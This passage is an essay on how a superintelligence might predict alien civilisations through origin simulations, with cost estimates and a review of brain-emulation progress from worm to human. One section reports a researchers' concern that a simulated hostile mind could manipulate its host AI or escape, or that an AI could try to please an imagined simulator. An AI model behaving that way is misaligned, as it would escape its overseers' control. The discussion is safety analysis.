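*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion is visible. If machines can spread quietly, an empty sky doesn't rule out neighbours or show that they travel fast. An AI also couldn't count on seeing them in time, so predicting them would be more valuable.

### Cheaper ways to predict

An AI may not need simulations to predict distant civilisations. Ngo proposes a general science of how civilisations develop, which he calls "psychohistory" after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. He hopes that a few principles will explain a great deal, as they do in evolution and economics. Civilisations might fall into a small number of clusters with similar values, and those that want to trade might deliberately make themselves easy to predict.

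Such a science would start with only one example, our own history. Ngo suggests testing its theories with simulations, and later with data from any aliens we meet. His science would therefore replace the huge samples in *Our Reality* but would still need some simulated histories.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI should instead reason about what nearly all civilisations could accept, because bargaining with imagined civilisations one at a time is inefficient. He suggests norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting consent before entering somebody's territory. These norms make sense for anything with an inside and an outside, from a cell to a country, so an AI might find them through something like moral philosophy.

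He supports this with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "everyone keeps the norm", and let □x mean "there is a proof of x". Suppose everyone keeps the norm whenever they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, this rule is □(□x → x) → x. It follows that everyone keeps the norm:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well.
2. Anyone with a proof of x can therefore extend it to a proof of □x → x, which gives □x → □(□x → x).
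3. Together with the rule, this gives □x → x.
4. We have now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the rule, x.

Nobody has to simulate anybody, and there is no infinite regress. But the proof assumes that everyone follows the rule. Reasoning can show which norms would be stable, but an AI would still need evidence of how many distant civilisations follow them. Some of Critch's readers doubted that many do. Most civilisations may have lost control to AIs that they built by accident, with values that are hard to guess, and the most aggressive expanders may own most of the resources.

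In *From AI to distant probes*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding suggests using probes to watch real young civilisations and learn what mature rivals elsewhere will be like. He expects technology to converge as everyone reaches the same physical limits, so the main things worth knowing about a rival would be its values and institutions. This information might be the most valuable resource a fully developed civilisation could acquire. Such a civilisation might even expand more slowly to avoid disturbing what it wants to study. Vinding offers all this as conjecture.

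The model of loud civilisations can be used to estimate roughly how many real cases there would be. If there are R quiet civilisations for every loud one, each loud civilisation's final territory contains about R of them on average. An R of 1,000 would be enough to estimate a share of about 10% with a standard error of one percentage point. But those thousand civilisations would be scattered across perhaps a million galaxies, and if each lasts a million years, which Hanson and colleagues consider generous, the probes would find mostly ruins. The sample would also be biased, because it would include only civilisations that didn't expand, and the AI most needs to know about those that did.

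Simulations avoid both the travel and the bias. Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) lists research on the Fermi paradox among their possible uses. Saad accepts that superintelligence might make such simulations obsolete, but thinks nobody should be very confident that it will. Even a superintelligence has limited computing power and can't predict a society exactly from fundamental physics, so it has to approximate. Simulations are often good for that, but so are statistical models, and a simulation can only work out the consequences of what its designers put into it.

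It seems most plausible that an AI would simulate enough histories to build and test a theory, check the theory against any real civilisations it found, and then use the theory for most of its predictions. It would still need origin simulations, but probably far fewer than in the vast ensemble in *Our Reality*.

### Why an early AI might avoid the subject

Some AI safety researchers think that the first powerful AIs should not model distant superintelligences. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, an AI might have to run something close to a working copy, which could then manipulate its host or escape. The AI might also decide that it is probably inside a simulation run by the superintelligence it is imagining, and try to please it. Or it might give in to a threat it had only predicted. Since no urgent task requires an early AI to think about aliens, these researchers would prefer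 to build one that doesn't. This may be hard, because a curious AI would start thinking about aliens as soon as it considered the Fermi paradox.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considered the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence a very weak concern. He also thought safety researchers should demand more evidence before raising worries that sound crazy, or nobody will listen when one of them is real. The reply was that the danger applies to a particular design, an AI with great computing power that its builders have deliberately restrained. A hostile mind simulated inside it would be smaller but unrestrained.

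Christiano is probably right that this shouldn't be a high priority for anybody. In any case, the argument is about AIs whose values and security people don't yet trust. Developers who accepted it would put off the demand for origin simulations until they had a system they trusted. The argument gives a secure superintelligence no reason to avoid learning about distant civilisations.

### The people in the simulations

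Detailed simulations of a civilisation may contain people who suffer, and an accurate simulation of history would include wars and plagues. Saad lists research among the activities that could make a simulation a catastrophe in itself. If technological progress continues for the next century, he puts the chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible at about 60%, and the chance that they are then run on a large scale at 75%, which makes about 45% overall. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that people would run them without realising that anyone inside was conscious.

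*Our Reality* argues that if we live in a simulation, the misery around us suggests that whoever runs it doesn't care. A commenter on the post replied that most of the misery might be fake, because a simulator could leave many apparent people without any experiences. A co-author who has chronic pain answered that he was as sure of his own suffering as of his own consciousness. The commenter still thought the suffering could be justified if the simulation's results prevented some greater disaster.

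A superintelligence might refuse on moral grounds to run such simulations, or might use versions too crude to contain people. That would reduce the number of simulated people, but the number could still be large. If nine in ten superintelligences refused and the rest carried on as before, the total would fall only by a factor of ten. The objection is strongest against simulating people to learn the norms of a cosmic host, because those norms could easily include a ban on doing so.

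## What an origin simulation would cost and where brain emulation enters

How much computing an origin simulation needs depends mostly on where the history starts. A complete simulation would cover a planet and its life, the evolution of nervous systems, the history of a society, and the years in which that society builds AI. Each stage allows different shortcuts, and only the last two contain anything like human minds.

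### The planet and its living things

A simulator has to accurately model the features of a planet that determine which creatures can live there and what they can later build, such as its climate, oceans and metal ores. It can ignore most of the rest. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, suggests leaving out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, reducing distant stars to the few properties anyone could observe, and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. He considers it obviously infeasible to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics.

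Bostrom was describing a simulation whose inhabitants must not notice anything odd. When a simulated chemist uses an electron microscope, his simulator only has to supply an image that looks unsuspicious. A forecaster has to supply the correct image, because what the chemist learns may determine whether that civilisation invents the transistor. But the forecaster has no real alien history to match, so the timing of individual storms doesn't matter as long as storms are about as frequent as they should be.

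### Re-running the evolution of nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They wanted to know whether engineers could get human-level AI this way, but the estimate also applies to an origin simulation.

The estimate starts with the world's 10¹⁹ insects and gives each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly. This is generous, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, or 10²⁵ after multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

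The cost per neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s and a realistic electrical model 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies the second figure by 1,000 to 10,000, while treating neurons in groups could make the simple model 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. The range is therefore from about 1 to 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than life:

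10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (1 to 1.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the low end doesn't follow from their own inputs.

Bostrom's 2003 paper cites a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles that engineers already understand. Re-running evolution would take that computer about 0.3 seconds at the low end and 120 years at the high end. Both figures cover only neurons. Closely modelling the chemistry inside cells and the surroundings that determine which animals survive could take far more computation.

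Shulman and Bostrom expect that an engineer could greatly reduce the computation needed, perhaps by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often doesn't favour intelligence at all. An engineer could put simulated animals in a simple artificial world and select directly for reasoning.

A forecaster trying to predict aliens can't use most of these savings. Breeding for test scores would produce intelligence, but the forecaster needs to know what evolves under natural selection, where parasites, hunger and early death probably affect what a species comes to care about. It would do better to save computation on insects and the many other small animals whose descendants will never build AI. It could model them as populations, as ecologists do, and simulate neurons only in the remaining lineages.

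### How lucky was evolution?

The number of planets a simulator would have to try is a bigger uncertainty. If a fraction p of suitable planets ever produce a technological species, the simulator must run about 1/p of them for each success. If p is one in a million, the low estimate rises from 0.3 seconds of the planet-sized computer's capacity to about four days, and the high estimate rises from 120 years to 120 million years. Abandoning hopeless planets early would reduce both figures.

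Humans can't infer p from their own existence, just as they can't infer how common life is. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this is true even if evolution succeeds on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. A superintelligence would have the same problem, because its makers also came from a planet where evolution succeeded.

The time an evolutionary step took on Earth is a poor guide to how long it usually takes. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's comparison with picking locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, which would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You hear only about the people who succeed. In Hanson's sample of a successful attempt, the three hardest locks took 15, 17 and 19 minutes, so their times don't show which was which. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt. Similarly, a step in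 evolution that took a few hundred million years on Earth might usually take trillions.

Animals on separate branches of the evolutionary tree provide better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants are clever too. This suggests that the path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extremely hard. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, so the origin of nervous systems could still have been a fluke. The final step to human intelligence could have been one too. The self-indication assumption would favour easy evolution almost regardless of the biology, which is a reason to be wary of using it here.

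A forecaster could avoid the problem by starting later, with a species that already has language and tools. But it would then learn nothing about how common such species are and would have to guess what they are like. A limited number of evolutionary runs could provide a range of plausible starting points.

### The history of a society

Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating every human mind that has ever lived:

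10¹¹ people × 50 years × 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations.

He rounded this to between 10³³ and 10³⁶, which is about ten times too low. He concluded that the planet-sized computer could do the job using less than a millionth of its power for one second. The corrected figure is at most 15 millionths, so the error doesn't affect his argument.

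Bostrom counts only the computation needed to simulate brains because he expects the rest of the simulation to add little. A person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so producing what people see and hear takes little computation compared with simulating their brains.

At the same level of detail per neuron, simulating evolution would take about 20 billion times as much computation as simulating all of human history. Nearly all the computation in a complete origin simulation would therefore go to animals that never build a civilisation.

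A simulator could skip most of the history as well. Bostrom mentions that it could leave out parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the gap. The same method could replace whole centuries, if the simulator wrote a suitable past into the libraries and memories of the first generation it simulated in full. But the invented past would have to resemble one that could really have happened. Otherwise the society would enter the age of AI with moral ideas and political rivalries that no real history would have produced.

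### The last fifty years

Suppose the simulator runs only the fifty years before superintelligence, with a population of 8 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* cites 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a central estimate for the brain's cognitive work, and it estimates that a detailed biological model would need up to about 10¹⁸ if the software used lower-precision arithmetic and updated synapses only when signals arrived. Fifty years is 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds on Bostrom's rounding, so at the lower figure the total is

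8 × 10⁹ people × 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 1.2 × 10³⁴ operations.

The table also shows what happens if the simulator models only the 10,000 people closest to AI development.

| People simulated | FLOP/s per brain | Total operations | Seconds of the planet-sized computer's capacity | Histories per second of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 million |
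| 8 billion | 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10³⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 83,000 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 67 trillion |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 67 billion |

No single history could finish that quickly, because each moment depends on the one before and light takes about 40 milliseconds to cross an Earth-sized planet. The computer would instead run a great many slower histories in parallel.

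Fully simulating 10,000 people instead of 8 billion would reduce the computation by a factor of 800,000 if everyone else could be left out. Much of this saving would disappear because the other people still have to vote, buy things and go to war. Bostrom calls people simulated only well enough to fool the fully simulated people "shadow-people", and says it is unclear how much less computation they would need. In this example, the shadow-people would together need more computation than the 10,000 unless each took less than 1/800,000 as much as a full person.

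The simulator also doesn't know at the start who the 10,000 will be, since many of them are children or not yet born. It could run a crude version first, see who ends up making the decisions, then go back and simulate those people in more detail. The added detail might change the history enough to put other people in charge, and the simulator would then have to repeat the process.

Bostrom noted that the computers used by the simulated people might eventually take more computation to simulate than the people themselves. The memo forecasts that by the end of 2026 the worldwide stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million Nvidia H100s, each of which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second when training AI. Reproducing the work of all these chips would take 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The 10,000 brains need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the lower figure or 10²² at the higher one, so the machines would take between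 four and 4,000 times as much computation as the people.

The simulator needn't model the electrons in the simulated computers. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that it is enough for them to behave roughly as the real technology would. Skipping the AI training is riskier, because the forecaster wants to know what that training produces.

### Scanned minds and generated minds

An emulation takes the contents of a mind from a scan, but a simulated alien has no original to scan, so the simulator would have to generate its mind. It would take the genome, or its alien equivalent, of a species that evolved in the simulation, grow a nervous system from it, and let the creature learn through a simulated childhood.

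A forecaster can do without much of the information in a brain scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human brain's wiring contains 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, a vast amount of which probably comes from a lifetime of experience. The human genome contains about 6 × 10⁹ bits, nearly three million times fewer. Copying a particular person requires the extra information, but a forecaster can use anyone who could have grown from that genome, as long as the simulation produces different kinds of people in the right proportions.

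Generating minds requires a model of how brains develop, which adds a lot to the simulation. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple argues that because thought is fast, an emulation can leave out slow machinery such as the networks through which genes regulate one another. But these networks help to build the brain, so a simulator would have to include them until the brain had grown, and could then switch to a simpler model.

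*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes a way of growing simulated humans. Researchers would simulate the chemistry of proteins, adjust the simulation until it matched experiments, and then train a model to reproduce its results with less computation. They would build models of the structures inside cells from the protein models, models of whole cells from those, and a simulated embryo from the cell models. They would start with roundworms and work up to humans, checking each embryo against real tissue before letting it develop further.

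The proposal's main argument is that a useful emulation has to learn, so it must already model how adult neurons form and remove connections. Simulating development from the start might not be much harder. This seems optimistic, because in an embryo billions of cells divide, migrate and connect to distant cells, which adult neurons rarely do. A better argument for the approach is that millions of identical proteins share the same parameters, so researchers have far fewer parameters to fit than parts to simulate.

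The post describes itself as very speculative and says the plan would probably work only if people pause AI development, probably for a long time. A superintelligence predicting aliens wouldn't need that pause, but the plan relies on experimental data at every stage, and nobody has such data for aliens. A model trained on human cells may fail on alien ones, even though the laws of chemistry are the same everywhere. AlphaFold, for example, learned from the structures of proteins found on Earth. Shortcuts learned from human data reduce the computation the method needs, but they also make it less trustworthy for aliens.

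Human scans would be most useful for testing the method. A simulator could grow thousands of humans from human genomes and compare their wiring and behaviour with those of scanned people. Emulating a scanned person would also help to locate mistakes. If the emulation behaved like the original but the humans grown from genomes didn't behave like people, the neuron rules would probably be right and the model of development or upbringing wrong.

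Success with humans wouldn't prove that the method works on anything else. A harder test would be to simulate an octopus growing from its genome, without adjusting the method to octopus data. Octopus brains have evolved separately from ours for more than half a billion years. But octopuses share our basic biochemistry, and aliens might not.

### How much detail is enough?

A forecaster may not need generated minds either. Another commenter on *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers simulate cars and aircraft without simulating molecules, because relying on large-scale regularities takes many orders of magnitude less computing. The computing needed for one detailed Earth could run a huge number of simplified ones. These might contain no conscious beings and still predict roughly what kind of AI would result.

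Crude versions of such simulations are already possible. Saad suggests scaling up strategy games, which simulate hundreds of interacting agents, and mentions a 2023 experiment that put 25 characters controlled by ChatGPT into a virtual social world. But ChatGPT can play a human because it learned from a huge amount of human writing. No alien writing is available, so a forecaster would first need another source of training data, perhaps more detailed simulations.

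A reply to the comment about aircraft was that brains are an exception, because they must be simulated in enough detail to make the decisions that evolved creatures would make, whereas butterflies need little more computing than a video game uses for them. The reply suggested that 10¹² to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain might be enough, without simulating molecules, because the uncertainty about which species evolve is so large anyway.

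Some evidence suggests that fine detail matters for character. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how a person thinks, and common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Yet patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. A crude model might therefore get a species' intelligence about right but its character wrong, and the forecaster mainly wants to know its character.

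That doesn't necessarily make a whole society hard to predict. Errors that make some simulated people too bold and others too timid would largely cancel out across a population, but an error that made everybody slightly too bold would not. Random errors in simulating the few people who control the leading AI projects wouldn't cancel out either.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a more general argument against shortcuts in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* He says the world is full of systems whose behaviour can, in general, be worked out only by running their rules step by step. If societies are like this, no simplified model will predict exactly what a particular one does. But a forecaster wants to know how often each outcome occurs, which can be much easier to predict. For example, we can predict roughly how many sixes will come up in 6,000 rolls of a die without being able to predict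 any single roll.

A more serious problem with simplified models is that running them more often doesn't correct their errors. If 10% of civilisations produce hostile superintelligences, 10,000 accurate histories are enough to estimate that share to within about 0.3 percentage points, but an estimate from a trillion runs of a crude model might still be off by ten percentage points.

The simulator could combine the two by running both models from the same starting points and using the average difference to correct the crude one. If they disagree about 2% of histories, it needs roughly

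10,000 × 0.02/0.09 ≈ 2,200

detailed histories to get the same accuracy, where 0.09 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% chance. If they disagree about 9% or more, the crude model saves nothing.

Aircraft engineers can ignore individual air molecules because their equations summarise the molecules' behaviour in a few measured numbers, such as viscosity. Nobody has measured the corresponding numbers for an alien society, but detailed simulations of minds are one way to find them.

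*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that deciding what to leave out also takes understanding. A superintelligence that knew how alien brains work could write simple models of alien minds directly and use detailed models only to check them.

The claim that emulation is for predicting aliens is partly right. Computing power is no obstacle for a civilisation with planet-sized computers, since even 8 billion detailed brains would use only twelve millionths of a second of one machine's capacity. But the minds in an origin simulation would be generated, not scanned, and most runs might not need detailed minds at all. The knowledge of how neurons work and which details matter would carry over from emulation research, with scanned humans as a test case. How much a superintelligence would use this knowledge depends on where a species' values come from. If they follow mostly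 from how the species feeds, breeds and lives together, a few detailed runs could confirm a general theory. If they depend on quirks of brain chemistry, a superintelligence would need detailed minds for every kind of alien it wanted to understand.

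## 2011 to 2026: what has been emulated and what a human brain would take

Emulation is useful, before or after superintelligence, only if somebody can build a model that behaves as the original brain would. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the evidence on five species up to September 2025. They looked at how many neurons researchers can record at once in a living animal, how much of the wiring they have mapped, and how well models reproduce activity and behaviour. They reserve the term "whole brain" for work that covers at least 90% of the neurons. By that standard, nobody had recorded the individual neurons of a whole brain in any species.

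| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped | What the best models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About 150 | Complete, in about ten animals | Crawling towards food |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80,000 | Whole brains scanned, tracing unfinished | Eye-position signals, holding still in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete, in a female brain and a male nervous system | Which neurons respond during feeding and grooming |
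| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million, in the cortex | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Responses in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | No particular person's brain activity |

### The worm

White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work, tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. They assembled the wiring diagram from parts of five worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

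The OpenWorm project began building a virtual worm in 2011. The worm could crawl, but signals ran only from its neurons to its body, so it couldn't respond to its surroundings. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added the missing feedback. Its builders modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and placed them in a soft body with 96 muscles. The model zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. When the builders removed its synapses, it could no longer move forward properly, so the network contributes to the movement.

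But BAAIWorm's builders had a computer adjust the strengths of the connections, which they hadn't measured, until the simulated neurons were active together in the same patterns as real ones. Many different sets of strengths could produce those patterns. The strengths also stay fixed while the model runs, so it can't learn, whereas real worms can learn to associate smells with food.

There is direct evidence that the worm's wiring diagram omits some of the signalling between its neurons. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues review includes neuropeptides, a large family of molecules that carry much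 of this signalling outside synapses.

Another approach is to predict neural activity from recordings alone, without modelling the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings of 284 worms and could predict about 15 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results continues, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings of about 8,400 worms.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the worm's nervous system, and imperfectly, after years of failure. It adds that fixating on such examples would give a misleading picture of the field. The worm is an awkward test case because many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and its body bends so much that the neurons are hard to track under a microscope.

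### The zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, which makes them the easiest vertebrates to record. In 2013, Ahrens and colleagues recorded about 80,000 of a larva's 100,000 neurons, but only once per second, and some of its neurons fire 40 or 50 times per second. A newer method captures more than 200 images per second and can detect single spikes, but it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in one fish.

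Several teams have scanned whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, although people were still correcting the computer's tracing of neurons in 2025. One of these brains belongs to the fish in ZAPBench, a public dataset of two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons. When the fish's connectome is ready, researchers will have both the wiring and the activity of most of one vertebrate's brain, and can test how well the wiring predicts the activity. A human emulation would depend on that prediction, since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain.

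A smaller test has already gone well. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of a fish's brainstem that holds the eyes in position. Their very simple model, which set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But this circuit has one fairly simple job, so the result is only weak evidence that the same approach would work for circuits that learn or make decisions.

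### The fly, and the claim of March 2026

The FlyWire Consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the computer's tracing took about 33 person-years, or 19 minutes per neuron, compared with 11 hours per neuron in a 2018 project.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) used this map to model over 127,400 of the neurons, enough to meet the 90% standard. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map provides the number of synapses in each connection, and a separate prediction of each neuron's transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They set the only remaining number, the strength of a single synapse, so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding muscle's neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

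The model then made 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91% were right. This is probably the best evidence from any animal that wiring alone determines a lot of what a brain does. The score is less impressive if many of the answers were easy to guess, and both behaviours involve fairly direct routes from sensing to movement. The model's neurons also fire only when stimulated, and the model doesn't learn.

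In early March 2026, the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of its brain activity. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's statement that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a body.

The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The brain is the 2024 model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, worked on the demonstration and also co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

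1. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out which other neurons respond.
3. The software reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, such as two for turning and one for walking forward.
4. Controllers that have already learned to imitate a fly's movements carry out the command, and this changes what the fly senses.

Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It calls the activity in the visual system, which fills much of the display, "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Hunger, hormones and learning are mostly missing from the emulation.

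*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video can't show whether the brain model is doing anything useful. In a real fly, at least 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into leg movements, and the demonstration includes none of them. A short script that told the body to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

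This criticism is right about the video, though the 2024 experiments provide separate evidence for the brain model. A useful check would be to shuffle the model's connections and run the demonstration again. If the fly still groomed and ate at the right times, the connectome would not be responsible for that behaviour. The company's account doesn't report such a test.

Andregg replied to critics that uploading has different levels. But if a simplified model with real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had already made one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, responded to the episode by asking the field to agree on definitions and tests of success, much as Zanichelli and colleagues had six months earlier.

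### The mouse

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and most of them are too deep to record. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings sample about a million neurons in the cortex twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues see no upcoming technology that could record the whole brain.

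The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. By January 2025, people had checked about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The next projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain.

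Models of the mouse brain cover only small regions. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated 52,000 detailed neurons in the visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections until firing rates matched recordings, and later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions. But the model didn't match a different kind of electrical measurement, and another team had to change the connections again, which shows that a model can match one set of recordings for the wrong reasons.

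Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings, without using the wiring. The network accurately predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this is a simulation, not an emulation.

### Schons's dates and prices

Max Schons, another of the 2025 report's authors, estimates that if somebody first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars. A human emulation would arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions.

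Schons calls these estimates optimistic and allows for error only towards higher costs and later dates. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He would add up to ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which would move the human dates to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The prices depend on mapping becoming much cheaper. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, compared with $16,500 for the original worm map. Even if the whole budget went on mapping, $1 billion would allow only $14 per neuron for a mouse brain, and $30 billion would allow 35 cents per neuron for a human brain. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

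Schons doubts that AI will speed up every part of the process equally, because much of the work is growing, slicing and staining tissue. The 2026 memo broadly agrees with his dates, but adds that he seems to have in mind a generic brain that can't learn, which is much less than a copy of a particular person.

### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the memo's estimate uses 100 bits to describe each one. Identifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, which leaves 63 for its strength, type and position. The total for all synapses is about two petabytes. Describing the neurons themselves adds less than 1%.

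At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a human brain would take up roughly half a million times as much storage as the wiring data extracted from them. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, at that resolution.

The table compares the two main methods. Electron microscopes image very thin slices. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to about 16 times its original length, so ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses.

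| Method | Speed of one microscope | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 200 million voxels per second | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 0.001 mm³ in 6.5 hours | 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with a microscope 56 times as fast | 0.056 mm³ in 6.5 hours | 16,000 |

The first method would cost around $100 billion and the last around $4 billion, according to the memo. The lower estimate depends on combining the faster microscope with tissue expanded enough to trace every neuron, which nobody has done yet.

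The electron microscopy estimate may also be too low. According to the memo, 20 microscopes "took" four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution. The figure is calculated from 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels scanned at 200 million per second, which would take 80 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues think a mouse brain would need 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Scaled up to a human brain, that is about half a million microscope-years.

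Two mistakes in the memo's plan for expansion microscopy matter less. The memo says that a one-millimetre block of tissue, expanded 16 times, would be 16 centimetres wide. The correct width is 1.6 centimetres, so the gel in process at any time would fill about 26 litres, not 26 cubic metres. The plan also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but that was the time for a thousandth of a block. Even the fast microscope would need nearly five days for a whole one. The memo's total of 16,000 microscopes already accounts for the longer imaging time.

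Expansion also lets researchers stain particular proteins to identify the kind of synapse, whereas electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. Each round of staining reveals four to six proteins, and Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five per round, 100 proteins would take 20 rounds and about 320,000 microscope-years, which would cancel expansion's advantage in microscope time over electron microscopy.

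Tracing the neurons is an even bigger obstacle. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron and had finished only 104 at the first release. At that speed, the whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Better software should remove most of this work. One promising method makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, so that a computer can match broken pieces of the same neuron. It made automatic tracing eight times as accurate in mice, but it uses viruses to deliver the genes to a living brain, which human volunteers might be reluctant to accept.

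### Why learning is the largest unknown

A scan shows a brain at one moment. An emulation has to compute everything that happens next from rules for how neurons behave, and those rules are harder to discover for longer timescales.

| Timescale | What changes | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron's voltage, and whether it fires | Well-tested equations, though the necessary detail is uncertain |
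| Up to a few seconds | Synapses that tire or become more responsive with use | Good models of some synapses |
| Minutes to hours | Lasting changes in the strength of synapses | Models that fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | Synapses that form or disappear | Little that a modeller could use |

Slow changes are difficult mainly because nobody can observe them well. To see how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would need to examine it in fine detail in a living brain, then again a day later, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Neurons in a dish are easier to observe repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

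Slow changes also involve more of the cell. A neuron's voltage depends mostly on its ion channels and inputs, while lasting memories depend on chains of enzymes, which genes are active and the production of new proteins. Sleep, stress and hormones affect all of these. Most existing models of learning are curves fitted to experiments and cannot represent influences such as poor sleep.

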